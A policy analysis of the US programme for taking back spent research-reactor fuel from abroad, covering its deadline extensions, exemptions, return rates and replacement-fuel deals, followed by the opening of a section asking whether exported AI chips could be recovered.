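### The double deadline of 1996

The original policy had two end dates. DOE would take any eligible fuel that an operator had discharged from a reactor by May 2006, and the operator had until May 2009 to deliver it. The last fuel needed time to become less radioactive before it could travel, and the three extra years also allowed for arranging the shipment and for delays. An operator whose fuel was already in storage in 1996 had 13 years to send it.

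The Department of Energy wrote in its Record of Decision that it and the State Department "do not seek to indefinitely accept" the fuel. Operators and their governments had to be ready to dispose of any fuel their reactors discharged after the ten years ended. But the eligibility rules did not require them to show a plan or report progress, so the end date was the only pressure on them to make a plan.

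DOE had considered a five-year term, but thought it would give operators too little time to arrange another way of disposing of their fuel, and that some would therefore refuse to convert. It also studied taking HEU fuel indefinitely, with a ten-year limit only for LEU, but rejected this because other countries would have had little reason to hurry with their own disposal arrangements. It expected ten years to be enough for those arrangements and for recovering all the spent HEU fuel that the United States had enriched.

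Setting an end date for HEU returns was risky, because an owner who missed it would keep the material DOE most wanted back. The date could speed up returns only if owners believed DOE would keep to it. They had some reason to doubt that, because DOE had repeatedly renewed the earlier Off-Site Fuels Policy before letting it lapse.

### The petition of 2003

DOE had assumed that by 2009 operators could send their LEU fuel elsewhere. Many had converted to uranium-silicide fuel, which the conversion program developed in the 1980s, and no plant would take it, for reasons given in NNSA's 2004 environmental review for the extension. Savannah River had concluded in 1983 that it could process silicide fuel, but DOE suspended processing there in the early 1990s. Laboratory trials showed that Dounreay could process it too, but the equipment for doing so on a larger scale would have been uneconomical,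 and the plant shut down in 1998 for other reasons. The French plant at La Hague would have had to change its process significantly to remove the silicide.

The conversion program was therefore developing another LEU fuel, made of uranium and molybdenum, that foreign plants could reprocess. This fuel ran into technical delays, and by 2004 DOE did not expect it before about 2010. Operators who had converted would still be discharging silicide fuel after May 2006, when the United States would stop accepting newly discharged fuel.

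On 15 October 2003 a group of foreign operators petitioned the US Secretary of Energy for an extension, according to Messick and Taylor (2005), in *The United States Foreign Research Reactor Spent Nuclear Fuel Acceptance Program*. The petitioners included operators in Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden. GAO reported that they cited the setbacks with the new fuel and feared having no way to dispose of the fuel they already had.

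Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham announced in April 2004 that he intended to extend the program, before DOE had begun the required environmental review. He also moved the program from DOE's environmental office to NNSA, after the department's Inspector General found that it was likely to recover only about half of the eligible HEU.

Edwin Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, was skeptical of extending the program. In *Extending the Foreign Spent Fuel Acceptance Program*, Lyman (2004) argued that the original program's limits had been delicately negotiated among many interested parties, and that DOE had since failed to develop a way to treat and dispose of the fuel. He doubted that security could justify accepting more LEU, and wanted criteria tying any further acceptance to the threat the material posed.

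The extension was mostly about LEU from converted reactors. The Inspector General had also recommended that DOE consider taking back American HEU that the program did not cover. DOE left that to a separate program because the environmental analysis needed to include this HEU would have delayed the extension.

The officials answered that ending the program would penalize the operators whom the United States had persuaded to convert to LEU, and operators still using HEU might then be less willing to convert. This is a good argument, but it rests on fairness and the future of the conversion program, not on any danger from the LEU itself.

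### The first extension

The Department of Energy's *Revision of the Record of Decision for a Nuclear Weapons Nonproliferation Policy* (2004), published on 1 December, moved both dates back by ten years. By then DOE had received only about 35 percent of the fuel it had expected. DOE said that some reactors had used their fuel more slowly than forecast, some countries had made other arrangements, and the new LEU fuels were late.

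Slow fuel use and the late arrival of LEU fuels were reasons to keep the offer open, because fuel that DOE had agreed to take would leave the reactors after the original deadline. Countries that had made other arrangements, as DOE had asked them to in 1996, did not need more time.

DOE had studied extensions of five and ten years, and its notice did not explain why it chose ten. The reason may have been the timetable for the new fuel. With a five-year extension, operators would have had to discharge their last eligible fuel by May 2011, only about a year after the new fuel was expected. That would hardly have been enough time to buy the new fuel, license it and convert their reactors.

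Australia had the strongest case for an extension. Its old HEU reactor was to close in 2006, and the LEU reactor replacing it was not eligible because it would start up long after 1996. Australia planned to run the replacement on the new reprocessable fuel, but that fuel was delayed, so the reactor would have to use the existing kind until about 2012. DOE, which had partly sponsored the new fuel's development, treated the change of reactor as effectively a conversion and agreed to take about 96 fuel elements.

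The extension covered more fuel than the reasons for it justified. DOE moved the delivery date for all eligible fuel, including fuel that had been cooling in storage pools for years. The delay in developing a new LEU fuel did not explain why an operator with HEU ready to ship in 2004 should have until 2019 to send it.

The original deadlines also seem to have been working for HEU. GAO found that operators in Australia, Germany, Greece, Portugal, Romania and Taiwan had agreed to convert or close their reactors by the program's 2006 deadline, and had signed contracts to return all their American HEU by its 2009 deadline. DOE could have kept the 2009 deadline for HEU already out of the reactors and extended the program only for the rest.

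### Exemptions instead of a general offer

The second extension was much narrower. On 22 December 2016 the head of NNSA signed a Policy on Exemptions, under which the agency may accept fuel after May 2019 only where there is a clear justification. NNSA's 2019 review of the policy lists three examples of what could count as one:

- a reactor that uses HEU shuts down or converts to LEU;
- there is a clear nonproliferation reason, such as removing a significant amount of HEU or separated plutonium from a site;
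- an operator met the program's criteria before the 2019 deadline but could not finish shipping for reasons outside its control.

The fuel must still meet the program's other rules. NNSA sets the date by which the fuel must leave the reactor. It decides how long the exemption lasts based partly on how promptly the country has committed to the program's goals. It also considers the material's amount, purity and vulnerability, and consults the DOE office that would have to store it.

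The policy moves partway toward the threat-based criteria that Lyman had asked for, but it offers less to operators who converted early. An operator that kept using HEU until after 2019 can ask for an exemption when it converts, but one that converted in the 1990s and has only LEU left does not obviously fit any of the policy's examples unless something prevented it from shipping. This can be defended, since some of the late converters had no suitable LEU fuel to convert to, and the list of examples is not exhaustive. But the first extension had been meant to protect the early converters.

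Case-by-case decisions also give operators less certainty. An operator's plan looks weaker to a licensing authority if it depends on a possible exemption rather than a published offer with a known date.

The third example seems to describe the TRIGA operators, but an exemption would not help them while Idaho remains closed to foreign fuel. The closure also affects a promise to Austria. In 2012 DOE planned to supply up to 88 partly used LEU elements from Idaho to a TRIGA reactor in Vienna, in exchange for the fuel already there, and to take those elements back around 2025. DOE was therefore planning for individual reactors beyond the 2019 deadline four years before it had a policy on exemptions.

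### The agreement with Japan

The largest exemption also came before the policy. In March 2014, shortly before a nuclear security summit in The Hague, DOE and Japan's science ministry signed a statement of intent, which NNSA reprinted in its 2019 review. DOE would accept up to 2,100 more spent fuel elements from five Japanese research reactors until May 2029, ten years after the program was due to close. Japan would send the United States all the HEU and plutonium from its Fast Critical Assembly by May 2019.

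The document notes an "explicit linkage" between reducing stocks of HEU and plutonium and operating the Acceptance Program, though it does not describe this as an exchange. Japan wanted somewhere to send its spent fuel so its research reactors could keep running, and DOE wanted the weapons-usable material.

Under the statement, Japan would pay for the spent fuel according to the fee policy in force when the statement took effect, which appears to protect Japan from later increases. The two sides would agree separately on who paid for removing the HEU and plutonium. Japan's atomic energy agency would also receive credits in LEU for the HEU it sent to the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. The program's ordinary terms do not offer such credits.

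Japan completed its part, the removal from the Fast Critical Assembly, in 2016. That was three years before the May 2019 deadline and the same year that NNSA signed the Policy on Exemptions. NNSA cites the removal as a key example of the second ground for an exemption, but the HEU and plutonium arrived in time and did not need one. The exemption was for the 2,100 spent fuel elements. Most of these were probably LEU, because the program's rules require an operator to send its HEU first.

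In effect, DOE agreed to take LEU fuel, which posed little weapons risk, in return for much more dangerous material from Japan. Japan had already delivered that material by the time NNSA published its review in 2019. The statement had made the fuel shipments conditional on an environmental review, so NNSA could in theory have refused them, but few governments would have made a similar deal afterwards.

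NNSA expected the Japanese fuel to fill 26 casks and need up to six voyages of about 33 days each through the Panama Canal. It also allowed for some Canadian fuel and thought any other exemptions would be small by comparison.

### The position in 2026

NNSA's April 2019 review found that extending the program to 12 May 2029 would not require a new environmental impact statement. In 2004 DOE had followed a similar finding with a revised Record of Decision. It is less clear whether the 2029 extension was formally adopted, because in May 2026 it was still described on DOE's web page for the review as something NNSA "proposes". The program has continued in practice, and the HEU from Venezuela arrived that same month, seven years after the general offer had expired.

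The 2019 review does not cover shipments after 12 May 2029. To accept fuel after that date, NNSA would need at least another review like those in 2004 and 2019.

### Did the extensions keep faith or reward delay?

One view is that the United States extended the deadline to keep its word to the operators who had converted. The outlets they were supposed to use by 2009 did not exist. Most of the evidence from 2003 and 2004 supports this view. The silicide fuel came from an American program, DOE had closed the American processing route, and the replacement fuel was late for reasons outside the operators' control. A firm deadline could not have made them use a plant that did not exist, although it might have led some to build their own storage.

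The other view is that each extension taught operators to wait for the next one. DOE had predicted in 1996 that an open-ended offer would weaken the incentive to find other arrangements. In 2009 the program's own staff reported in *The United States Foreign Research Reactor (FRR) Spent Nuclear Fuel (SNF) Acceptance* (Messick, Taylor and Niehus) that some operators were cancelling or rescheduling shipments to put off the cost, which was "not the intent of the extension". They expected a rush near the end and warned that DOE might then have to accept shipments only from the operators with the greatest need. In the meantime, the storage sites had to keep staff and equipment ready without knowing when fuel would come.

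An operator with room in its storage pool had a simple financial reason to wait. Suppose that in 2009 it had 500 kilograms of aluminum-based LEU fuel, for which the maximum fee was then $1.875 million. If it could earn 4 percent a year and expected the fee to stay the same, the cost in 2009 of paying ten years later would be

1.875 / 1.04¹⁰ ≈ $1.27 million.

If the fee stayed the same, an operator that waited from 2009 to 2019 would save about $600,000, or a third of the fee, less the cost of ten more years of storage. It was reasonable to expect this, because the fee had not changed since 1996. But NNSA doubled the LEU fee by 2014. Paying $3.75 million in 2019 was equivalent to paying about $2.53 million in 2009, so the operator would have done better to ship at once. A later deadline with a fixed fee rewarded delay, and a fee that was certain to rise each year would have reduced that reward.

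It is harder to tell how many operators waited. Shipments by sea slowed from roughly 20 casks a year between September 1996 and April 2004 (about 157 in total) to about seven a year from then until July 2017 (93 in total). But part of the early traffic was fuel that had piled up while the United States was accepting almost none, and reactors were using less fuel than DOE had forecast. The rush that the staff feared does not seem to have come. NNSA's forecast implies that only a dozen or so casks would arrive by sea between July 2017 and the May 2019 deadline. Some of the operators who put off their shipments had probably found another outlet or decided to keep their fuel. Operators did not generally wait for the last possible date.

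The extension does not appear to have stopped the return of HEU. By late 2004, 11 countries had sent back all their eligible American HEU, and by late 2009, 18 had. This suggests that the operators who delayed mainly held LEU, which could stay in a storage pool for a few more years with little harm to the program's main purpose.

Japan fits the second view best. Its reactor operators were among those who petitioned in 2003, and in 2014 Japan obtained another ten years for the same kind of fuel. In 1996, DOE forecast that Japan would have 2,981 aluminum-based elements to return. Japan had sent back 1,530 by April 2004, so returning the full 2,100 as well would bring the total to at least 3,630, or 649 more than the forecast. The statement of intent includes joint research on transmutation, which converts long-lived nuclear waste into other chemical elements, but it does not require Japan to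 have its own way to dispose of research reactor fuel by 2029.

The Netherlands shows that a country could prepare for the end of the program. It finished its own store in 2003, while the original deadline still stood, though it would probably have built the store anyway because it also holds waste from power reactors. Japan, Germany and Sweden had nuclear power programs too, and it was more reasonable to expect progress from them than from a country whose only reactor belonged to a university. In 2004 DOE could have granted the extra years on condition that countries with power programs shipped their remaining HEU by 2009 and produced a plan for their LEU. That would still have protected operators who had nowhere else to send their fuel, and given governments with other options a reason to develop them.

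## How much fuel came back, and why did the rest stay away?

By late 2004, eight years into the Acceptance Program, reactor operators had returned a little under a quarter of the eligible HEU. NNSA expects that by May 2029 it will have received 36 percent of the combined weight of HEU and LEU originally forecast. Most of the shortfall is LEU, and some of the unreturned HEU went to other safe destinations. But some owners kept their HEU because they were still using it and could not afford a replacement, and a few governments would not discuss giving it up.

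### HEU returned by 2004

In a November 2004 audit, GAO put the eligible HEU at about 5,000 kilograms and the amount returned at 914 kilograms, enough for an estimated 20 nuclear weapons. The 5,000 kilograms is the weight at export, while the 914 kilograms is the weight after use. The returned HEU weighed 1,159 kilograms before use, so 23 percent is a fairer figure for the share returned than the 18 percent obtained by dividing 914 by 5,000. Operators had also returned 1,887 kilograms of LEU out of about 15,000, although reactors had probably not yet discharged much of the rest.

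DOE's own figure for 2004 was higher, at about 35 percent of the fuel it had expected. DOE was probably counting fuel elements, because the HEU and LEU returned by then came to only about 16 percent of the expected weight.

Of the 34 countries with eligible HEU, 11 had returned all of it, 11 had returned some and 12 had returned none. Most of the countries that had finished had owned little. By elimination from GAO's tables, the 11 that had finished were Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Denmark, Italy, the Philippines, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Thailand. Together they had sent back 142 kilograms. Japan had returned 537 kilograms and still had more.

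The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Recovery of Highly Enriched Uranium Provided to Foreign Countries* (2004), the audit that led DOE to move the program to NNSA, predicted that DOE would recover only about half of the eligible HEU, partly because participation was voluntary. According to Government Executive's *Energy Department restructures efforts to recover foreign uranium* (2004), the Inspector General found that 12 of 33 countries had chosen not to take part.

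The Inspector General called four of the countries outside the program "sensitive", and they held at least 56 kilograms of American HEU. The audit did not name them, but the Arms Control Association's *Energy Dept. Reshuffles Nonproliferation Program* reports that Iran, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were not taking part at the time. The 56 kilograms was only about 1 percent of the eligible HEU but was enough for two nuclear explosives, so the share of fuel returned, by weight, is a poor guide to how much danger the program removed.

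### What NNSA expects by 2029

NNSA's 2019 review gives the most complete later figures. It compares the original forecast with what the program had received or expected to receive by May 2029. All weights are for the uranium before it was used in a reactor.

| Fuel | Forecast (MTHM) | Received or expected by 2029 (MTHM) | Share of mass | Share of elements | Share of casks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
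| Aluminum-based, by sea | 13.71 | 6.31 | 46% | 59% | 41% |
| Aluminum-based, from Canada | 4.48 | 0.24 | 5% | 42% | 42% |
| TRIGA, by sea | 1.03 | 0.44 | 42% | 51% | 17% |
| Total | 19.22 | 6.99 | 36% | 55% | 37% |

The program would receive 12,562 of 22,839 elements and 355 of 958 casks, though some of this is still a forecast. NNSA wrote in 2019 that about 5 metric tons had arrived, or 26 percent of the original estimate, and much of the remainder depends on Japan using its exemption. The 13.5 kilograms that Nuclear News reports from Venezuela in 2026 barely changes the total.

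Canada accounts for more than a third of the shortfall in uranium. The fuel elements it returned or was expected to return contain about 0.2 kilograms of uranium each, compared with 1.6 kilograms in the forecast. HEU elements contain much less uranium than LEU elements, so Canada probably sent mainly HEU and kept its LEU. Without Canada, the take-up by mass would be 46 percent.

Most of the shortfall elsewhere must be LEU too. Operators had returned about 1.2 of the 5 metric tons of eligible HEU by 2004. Even if they returned no more after that, HEU would account for only about 3.8 of the 12.2 missing tons, and more than two-thirds would be LEU. When that LEU stayed abroad, the United States lost some fee income but left very little weapons material behind.

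Some of the LEU that DOE expected back may never have become spent fuel, because some reactors used their fuel more slowly than DOE had forecast. This part of the gap is a forecasting error, not a refusal to take part.

The number of casks is an even worse measure, because DOE had expected about 30 TRIGA elements in each cask and the later figures work out to almost 90. The 17 percent in the table therefore reflects fuller casks as well as fuel that was not returned.

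NNSA also publishes a much larger total of more than 7,350 kilograms removed since 1996. That total covers several programs and includes plutonium, so dividing it by the 5,000 kilograms of eligible HEU would not give the share returned. *The NNSA Global Threat Reduction Initiative's Efforts* (Staples 2010) reported an earlier total of about 2,532 kilograms removed, or 55 percent of the target, but this also combined American material, Russian material and the gap material that neither country's return program covered.

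### The HEU outside the program

Most of the HEU that the United States exported was never eligible for return. The Inspector General found that the program covered only about 5,200 of 17,500 kilograms. DOE had written the 1996 rules for research reactor fuel, and they excluded fuel for fast reactors and other special types. Nearly 80 percent of the excluded HEU was in Germany and France, according to the Arms Control Association. By 2004, the program had brought back about 7 percent of all the HEU the United States had exported.

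Seven years after the Inspector General advised DOE to consider taking this HEU back, most of it was still ineligible. NNSA officials told GAO for a 2011 audit that more than 10,000 kilograms was in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan that the United States had no way to dispose of. They considered this fuel adequately protected. Another 2,000 kilograms, mostly in the European Atomic Energy Community, was either in use or also adequately protected.

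It was reasonable to remove HEU from poorly guarded sites before taking it from a large nuclear center in Germany. But the officials had limited evidence that the remaining HEU was safe. American agreements with these countries gave the United States no specific right to inspect security. American teams made 55 visits to foreign sites between 1994 and 2010 and found that security met international guidelines only about half the time.

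A later GAO audit found 11 foreign sites that U.S. agencies had not visited for decades, holding about 3,600 kilograms of American HEU between them (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015, *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material*). Nearly two-thirds of that HEU was unirradiated, the kind that is easiest to steal.

The total of 17,500 kilograms is doubtful. GAO treats it as the amount exported, while Government Executive describes it as the amount other countries still held in 1993. That year, American agencies could confirm the location of only 1,160 kilograms. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear exports, later counted about 22,600 kilograms exported since 1957. Breaking Energy reports that the staff could not reconcile the records for about 1,600 kilograms of those exports, more than operators had returned under the program by 2004.

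Bradley and Tabirian cite a 2013 estimate that more than 13,000 kilograms of American HEU remained abroad. That is not much more than the 12,400 kilograms that NNSA officials had called ineligible two years earlier. The counts are too rough to subtract one from the other, but they suggest that most of the American HEU still abroad was material the program had never offered to take.

### Fuel with years of use left

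Many owners of eligible HEU did not need to get rid of it. A July audit of the conversion program (GAO 2004) listed 20 foreign reactors that could have run on LEU but still used American HEU. Fourteen had no plans to convert. Most of these used so little fuel that their supply would last many years, and some had enough for the life of the reactor. To convert, their operators would have had to buy new fuel and discard usable fuel they had already paid for.

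The American offer worked best on operators who used a lot of fuel. The HFR reactor at Petten in the Netherlands consumed about 38 kilograms of HEU a year, so its operator regularly had to buy new fuel and dispose of spent fuel. A 1992 law allowed the United States to export HEU only to operators who agreed to convert when they could, and DOE took back spent fuel on a similar condition. Petten's operator agreed to convert, as did the operator of Germany's FRJ-2, which did so to return its spent fuel. GAO found that these two reactors were the largest users among the 20 reactors.

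An operator with a nearly inexhaustible supply of fuel did not have to ask the United States for more, and its disposal costs might be decades away, so even returning the fuel free of charge was unattractive.

Jamaica had one of these reactors. Its operator told GAO that LEU would improve the reactor's performance, but the new fuel would cost $1.5 million, which it could not afford. The HEU already in the reactor would last perhaps another 20 years, so the operator planned to keep using it. Mexico's operator was also willing to convert but lacked the money.

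DOE's policy did not allow it to buy replacement fuel for reactors that used American HEU, so Jamaica and Mexico could not get this help. DOE had paid for replacement fuel only once, when it spent $4 million on LEU for Romania in exchange for the return of Russian HEU to Russia. DOE officials told GAO that they were considering changing the policy.

In Turkey, the operator had partly converted its reactor but did not have enough LEU fuel to finish. It could not return its HEU until the conversion was complete, so the HEU stayed in Turkey. DOE would have recovered it sooner by supplying the missing LEU.

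The United States had the same problem at home. Six American university reactors that could have converted were still using HEU in 2004 because DOE had not funded the conversions. Their operators all said they would convert once it did. Another university had converted in 2000 and wanted to return its old HEU, but DOE had still not collected it. DOE regarded these reactors as a low priority because they used less than a kilogram of HEU a year.

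### Transport, export rules and politics

Some owners kept their HEU even though they had no further use for it. One was the Austrian university that could not pay for transport, though a shared shipment might have solved that problem.

Israel faced a legal obstacle to converting its research reactor to LEU. A State Department official said the reactor's operators were interested in converting. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member governments agree on common rules for nuclear exports in order to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, barred LEU exports to countries that had not accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. Israel had not, so no member could supply the replacement fuel, and this helped keep HEU in use.

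Closing the reactor would have solved this, since Israel could then have returned the HEU without needing LEU. GAO's July audit recorded a planned shutdown, but by November GAO listed Israel as having no plans to convert the reactor or return the HEU.

Neither cost nor fuel supply explains why Iran and Pakistan did not return their HEU. Both countries had already converted their reactors, and the United States would have paid for transport. Both governments refused a free return when American officials approached them informally, so a lower fee or a later deadline would have made no difference. The State Department official thought it would take a political breakthrough like those that preceded the removal of Russian HEU from Serbia in 2002 and Libya in 2004.

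This small group is the program's clearest failure. The HEU was eligible for return, the reactors no longer needed it, and it was in countries that worried American officials. But DOE had few ways to change the result. It could make returns easier for willing governments and leave the State Department to persuade the others.

### Owners with another outlet

In 2004, six countries were arranging their own disposal of HEU: Argentina, Belgium, Canada, France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Belgium, France and the United Kingdom were also among the 12 countries that had returned no HEU under the program. They were doing what DOE had asked of them in 1996, so it would be misleading to count them as failures.

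How much the United States gained depended on what happened to the uranium. Belgium sent HEU to a French plant that diluted it to LEU, which was at least as good as returning it to Savannah River, where it might sit in a pool for decades. Keeping HEU undiluted in the Dutch store was a less complete solution, but much better than leaving the fuel in a university's storage pool.

Argentina combined several methods. It agreed with DOE to dilute part of its American HEU and make LEU fuel for its own reactors. It would also convert RA-6, its last reactor running on HEU, and return that reactor's fuel to the United States. In a progress report in the same conference volume as Staples, Argentina's atomic energy commission describes two contracts signed with NNSA in October 2005 that included an exchange of HEU for LEU. RA-6 started up with its new core in January 2009.

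GAO did not say how much HEU each country disposed of in these ways. France, the United Kingdom and Canada had been among the largest buyers, so they may account for a large share of the eligible HEU that never came back. It is impossible to say how much of the roughly 3,800 kilograms not returned by 2004 had been safely diluted, how much was in secure storage and how much was still in use.

### Mexico's exchange

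The operator of Mexico's research reactor was willing to give up its HEU but had no money, so it needed help from other countries. Talks about the reactor, a TRIGA at Ocoyoacac, began in the early 2000s. In April 2010, the leaders of Mexico, the United States and Canada announced at a nuclear security summit that they would work together to convert it. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States to remove HEU from Mexico* (2011), Mexico would give up about 10.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 70 percent and receive about 113 kilograms of LEU in new fuel. The United States would pay for the fuel, and Canada also contributed to the cost of the conversion.

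Money alone did not settle the negotiations over Mexico's TRIGA reactor. *Negotiation Experience in the Fuel Conversion for the TRIGA Reactor in Mexico* (Mota 2012), written by an official at the institute that runs the reactor, says that DOE offered to finance the whole project at the beginning of the formal negotiations. The harder problem was Mexican law, under which all nuclear fuel in the country belongs to the nation, wherever it came from. An official who gave it away without getting enough in return could be accused of damaging national property.

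The nuclear workers' union opposed the plan. It argued that the government could authorize the use of the fuel but could not dispose of it, and that the reactor would never again reach its full power of 1 megawatt. The reactor did reach that power after the conversion, and ran at it for 20 hours in a test. The union's objections made it important for the government to show that Mexico was getting a good deal.

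Mexico therefore insisted that the agreement be an exchange. The IAEA, which acted as intermediary, had previously made agreements only to supply LEU and worried about being drawn into a commercial dispute. It agreed once the commercial terms were confined to a separate arrangement between Mexico and the United States. The negotiators then made sure the new fuel was worth at least as much as the old by estimated cost, uranium-235 content and remaining service life.

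The 10.8 kilograms of HEU were enriched to 70 percent, so they contained about 7.6 kilograms of uranium-235. The LEU that the United States supplied in exchange was enriched to just under 20 percent and contained about 22 kilograms. Mexico therefore received nearly three times as much of the useful isotope, in a form that, unlike the HEU, could not be used in a bomb.

To recover the HEU, the United States had to make a concession too, accepting a weaker right to recall the LEU that replaced it. The standard American diplomatic note would have required Mexico to return the LEU if Mexico broke certain conditions. Mexican officials could not promise this because, under Mexican law, the fuel lost its foreign origin once Mexico owned it. The two governments agreed instead that the United States would make any such request through the IAEA and that they would then consult each other. The trade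 was sensible because the LEU was much less dangerous than the HEU.

The order of the shipments also protected Mexico, which received enough new fuel for a full core before it gave up any HEU. *Main Activities Performed for TRIGA Reactor Core Conversion* (Flores Callejas, 2012) reports that 85 of the 125 new fuel elements arrived in December 2011, and the new core needed only 77. The fresh HEU left on 14 February 2012, the same day that the other 40 elements arrived, and the spent HEU followed nine days later. NNSA announced on 20 March that all the HEU was gone, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *All HEU is removed from Mexico* (2012).

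### Did replacement fuel make the difference?

In Mexico, replacement fuel was almost certainly necessary. The operator was willing to convert in 2004 but said it lacked the money, and it converted after the United States and Canada agreed to pay. The summit probably helped speed up the conversion, since earlier talks had gone on for years, but political attention could not have kept the reactor running without fuel.

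The evidence from other former holdouts is weaker. DOE's 2012 plan for Austria was also a swap, exchanging partly used LEU elements for the fuel in a Vienna reactor. This was probably the reactor whose operator had not decided in 2004 whether to finish converting it, not the one whose operator lacked money for transport. By early 2010, Turkey and South Korea were on Staples's list of countries that had given up all their HEU, but he did not explain what had changed. Turkey must have found the LEU it needed or stopped using the reactor. South Korea's remaining HEU was fresh fuel from a reactor that had already closed, so it had no use for a replacement core.

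By 2009 NNSA had converted every research reactor in the United States that could use existing LEU fuels, including the university reactors that had been waiting for money five years earlier. Federal rules required many of these operators to convert once funding and a suitable fuel were available, so they had less choice than foreign operators. Still, the conversions show that a lack of money, not a technical objection to LEU, had been holding the universities back.

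Jamaica had to wait longer. GAO still listed its reactor as using HEU in September 2009, five years after the operator had said what the new fuel would cost. In the meantime, NNSA was paying to protect HEU at Jamaica's reactor and others like it, and had spent about $8 million on security at 18 foreign reactors. At one reactor that GAO visited but did not name, the security work already done, further improvements and several years of maintenance would together cost about $1.8 million, more than the $1.5 million Jamaica had needed for LEU fuel.

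Security upgrades were still necessary where conversion would take years or the owner refused to give up the HEU. But where an operator was willing to convert and lacked only the replacement fuel, buying that fuel could cost no more than guarding the HEU, and would allow the HEU to be removed permanently. NNSA would also have had to pay for transport, so the saving at any one reactor is uncertain.

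DOE could probably have afforded a wider offer. Buying fuel for all 14 foreign reactors that had no plans to convert would have cost $21 million to $56 million, using Jamaica's $1.5 million and the $4 million DOE spent in Romania as the low and high figures per reactor. By comparison, DOE had spent $116.1 million on the Acceptance Program by 2004. The estimate is rough because reactors need different amounts of fuel and the Romanian purchase did not complete the conversion. Some of the 14 were in rich countries such as France and Japan, where operators could have bought the fuel themselves if they had wanted to convert.

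Senator Dianne Feinstein, who had written to DOE in 1996 about the shipments through Concord, proposed something similar in April 2004. Government Executive reports that her bill would have given a new task force $40 million for the next fiscal year and let it offer "tailored" and "flexible" incentives to countries that gave up nuclear material. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, also wanted a task force that could go to the most dangerous sites and remove the HEU quickly.

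Messick (2008), in *Foreign Research Reactor (FRR) Spent Nuclear Fuel (SNF) acceptance program*, reports that by 2008 NNSA was asking reactor operators how it could include eligible reactors that had not yet taken part. The answer for operators like Mexico's, available since 2004, was to pay for the new fuel and deliver it before taking the old fuel away.

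## Which exported AI chips could be taken back, and has anyone proposed it?

Nearly all exported AI chips are still useful to their owners, unlike most of the spent fuel that reactor operators returned. The US government has no general power to demand these chips back. It could most easily recover those that American companies own in foreign data centers, and perhaps some that foreign buyers have not yet put to use. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would register existing chips, check their location or gather them at monitored sites. None of the prominent proposals appears to call for the exporter to buy the chips back.

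### What an AI chip is, and why a government might want it returned

An AI chip is a processor that can do a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is what training and running AI models requires. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. The H100 cost $34,000 when it was released in 2022, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organization Epoch AI. The largest AI projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips.

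American companies design most AI chips, but TSMC makes nearly all of them, mainly in Taiwan. A chip that a Malaysian company buys from Nvidia may never have been in the United States, so a take-back program could be bringing it there for the first time.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, because the chips could help China build more capable AI, including for military use. It tightened the rules in 2023 and extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip Nvidia sold for the Chinese market, but partly relaxed them later that year. In December 2025, President Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank that opposed the decision.

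Stricter export rules can stop future sales, but they don't bring back chips already exported. A government that regretted a sale, or found that a friendly buyer had passed the chips to a rival, would have to recover them or find a way to limit their use. Governments that agreed to restrict AI development would face the same problem with every large stock of chips, including their own.

### Who owns the chips abroad?

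Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. All five run data centers in other countries, so some of the chips abroad belong to American companies. Google has kept most of its TPUs for its own data centers, although it began selling them to other companies in 2026. An American owner could ship its chips home without asking a foreign buyer to give them up, but it would have to break or renegotiate its contracts with local customers.

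Nvidia mostly sells its chips outright. The buyer may be a foreign cloud company, a government or a trader, and often rents the chips to somebody else. Epoch AI notes in its data on chip ownership that most developers of frontier AI models do not own the chips they use. A government that wanted to take back the chips a particular developer uses might therefore have to negotiate with a different company, perhaps in another country.

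Renting out chips is also an alternative to taking them back, because a cloud company can cut off a customer without moving any equipment. American export rules do not generally require companies to cut off Chinese customers. According to Epoch AI, these customers can usually rent chips outside China, subject to limits on use and checks against sanctions lists. If the United States recovered chips from China but still allowed these rentals, the former owners could use them to replace at least some of the lost capacity.

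### What does US export law still control?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the Export Administration Regulations. These apply to a controlled chip wherever it is, and they cover many chips from Taiwan because TSMC uses American technology to make them. A foreign owner may need an American license to send a chip on to a third country, which is called re-exporting, or to transfer it to a new user in the same country.

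BIS can attach conditions to a license, such as limits on who may use the chips or a duty to report on them. An owner who breaks the rules risks fines, prosecution and the loss of access to American goods. These powers resemble the vetoes the United States kept over the uranium it sold after 1964. BIS can forbid a transfer, but no general rule lets the agency order the owner of a lawfully exported chip to return it.

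The regulations do require some returns. An exporter who uses the license exception for temporary exports must normally bring the goods back within a year. Another exception lets a supplier replace a faulty part without a new license if the old part is destroyed or returned to the supplier. An exporter could also lease chips instead of selling them and require their return in the contract.

BIS could probably also write a duty of return into new licenses, but sales to many allied countries need no license, so the condition could not be attached to them. Axios' *Nvidia and AMD chips could be subject to U.S. approvals* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the administration was considering rules that would have required foreign buyers to get American approval. The leaked draft varied its terms by purchase size, with the lowest tier covering fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent.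 According to Fudan University, the administration withdrew the draft before issuing it.

A return condition would still be hard to enforce against an unwilling owner. American officials cannot seize property in another country, so they would need help from that country's government or a threat that mattered to the owner, such as cutting off further chip sales.

### How many chips are outside the United States?

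The five largest designers, including China's Huawei, had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Because this total counts powerful and weak chips alike, analysts often use H100-equivalents instead. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its maximum number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. A newer TPU that can do 2.3 times as many operations counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

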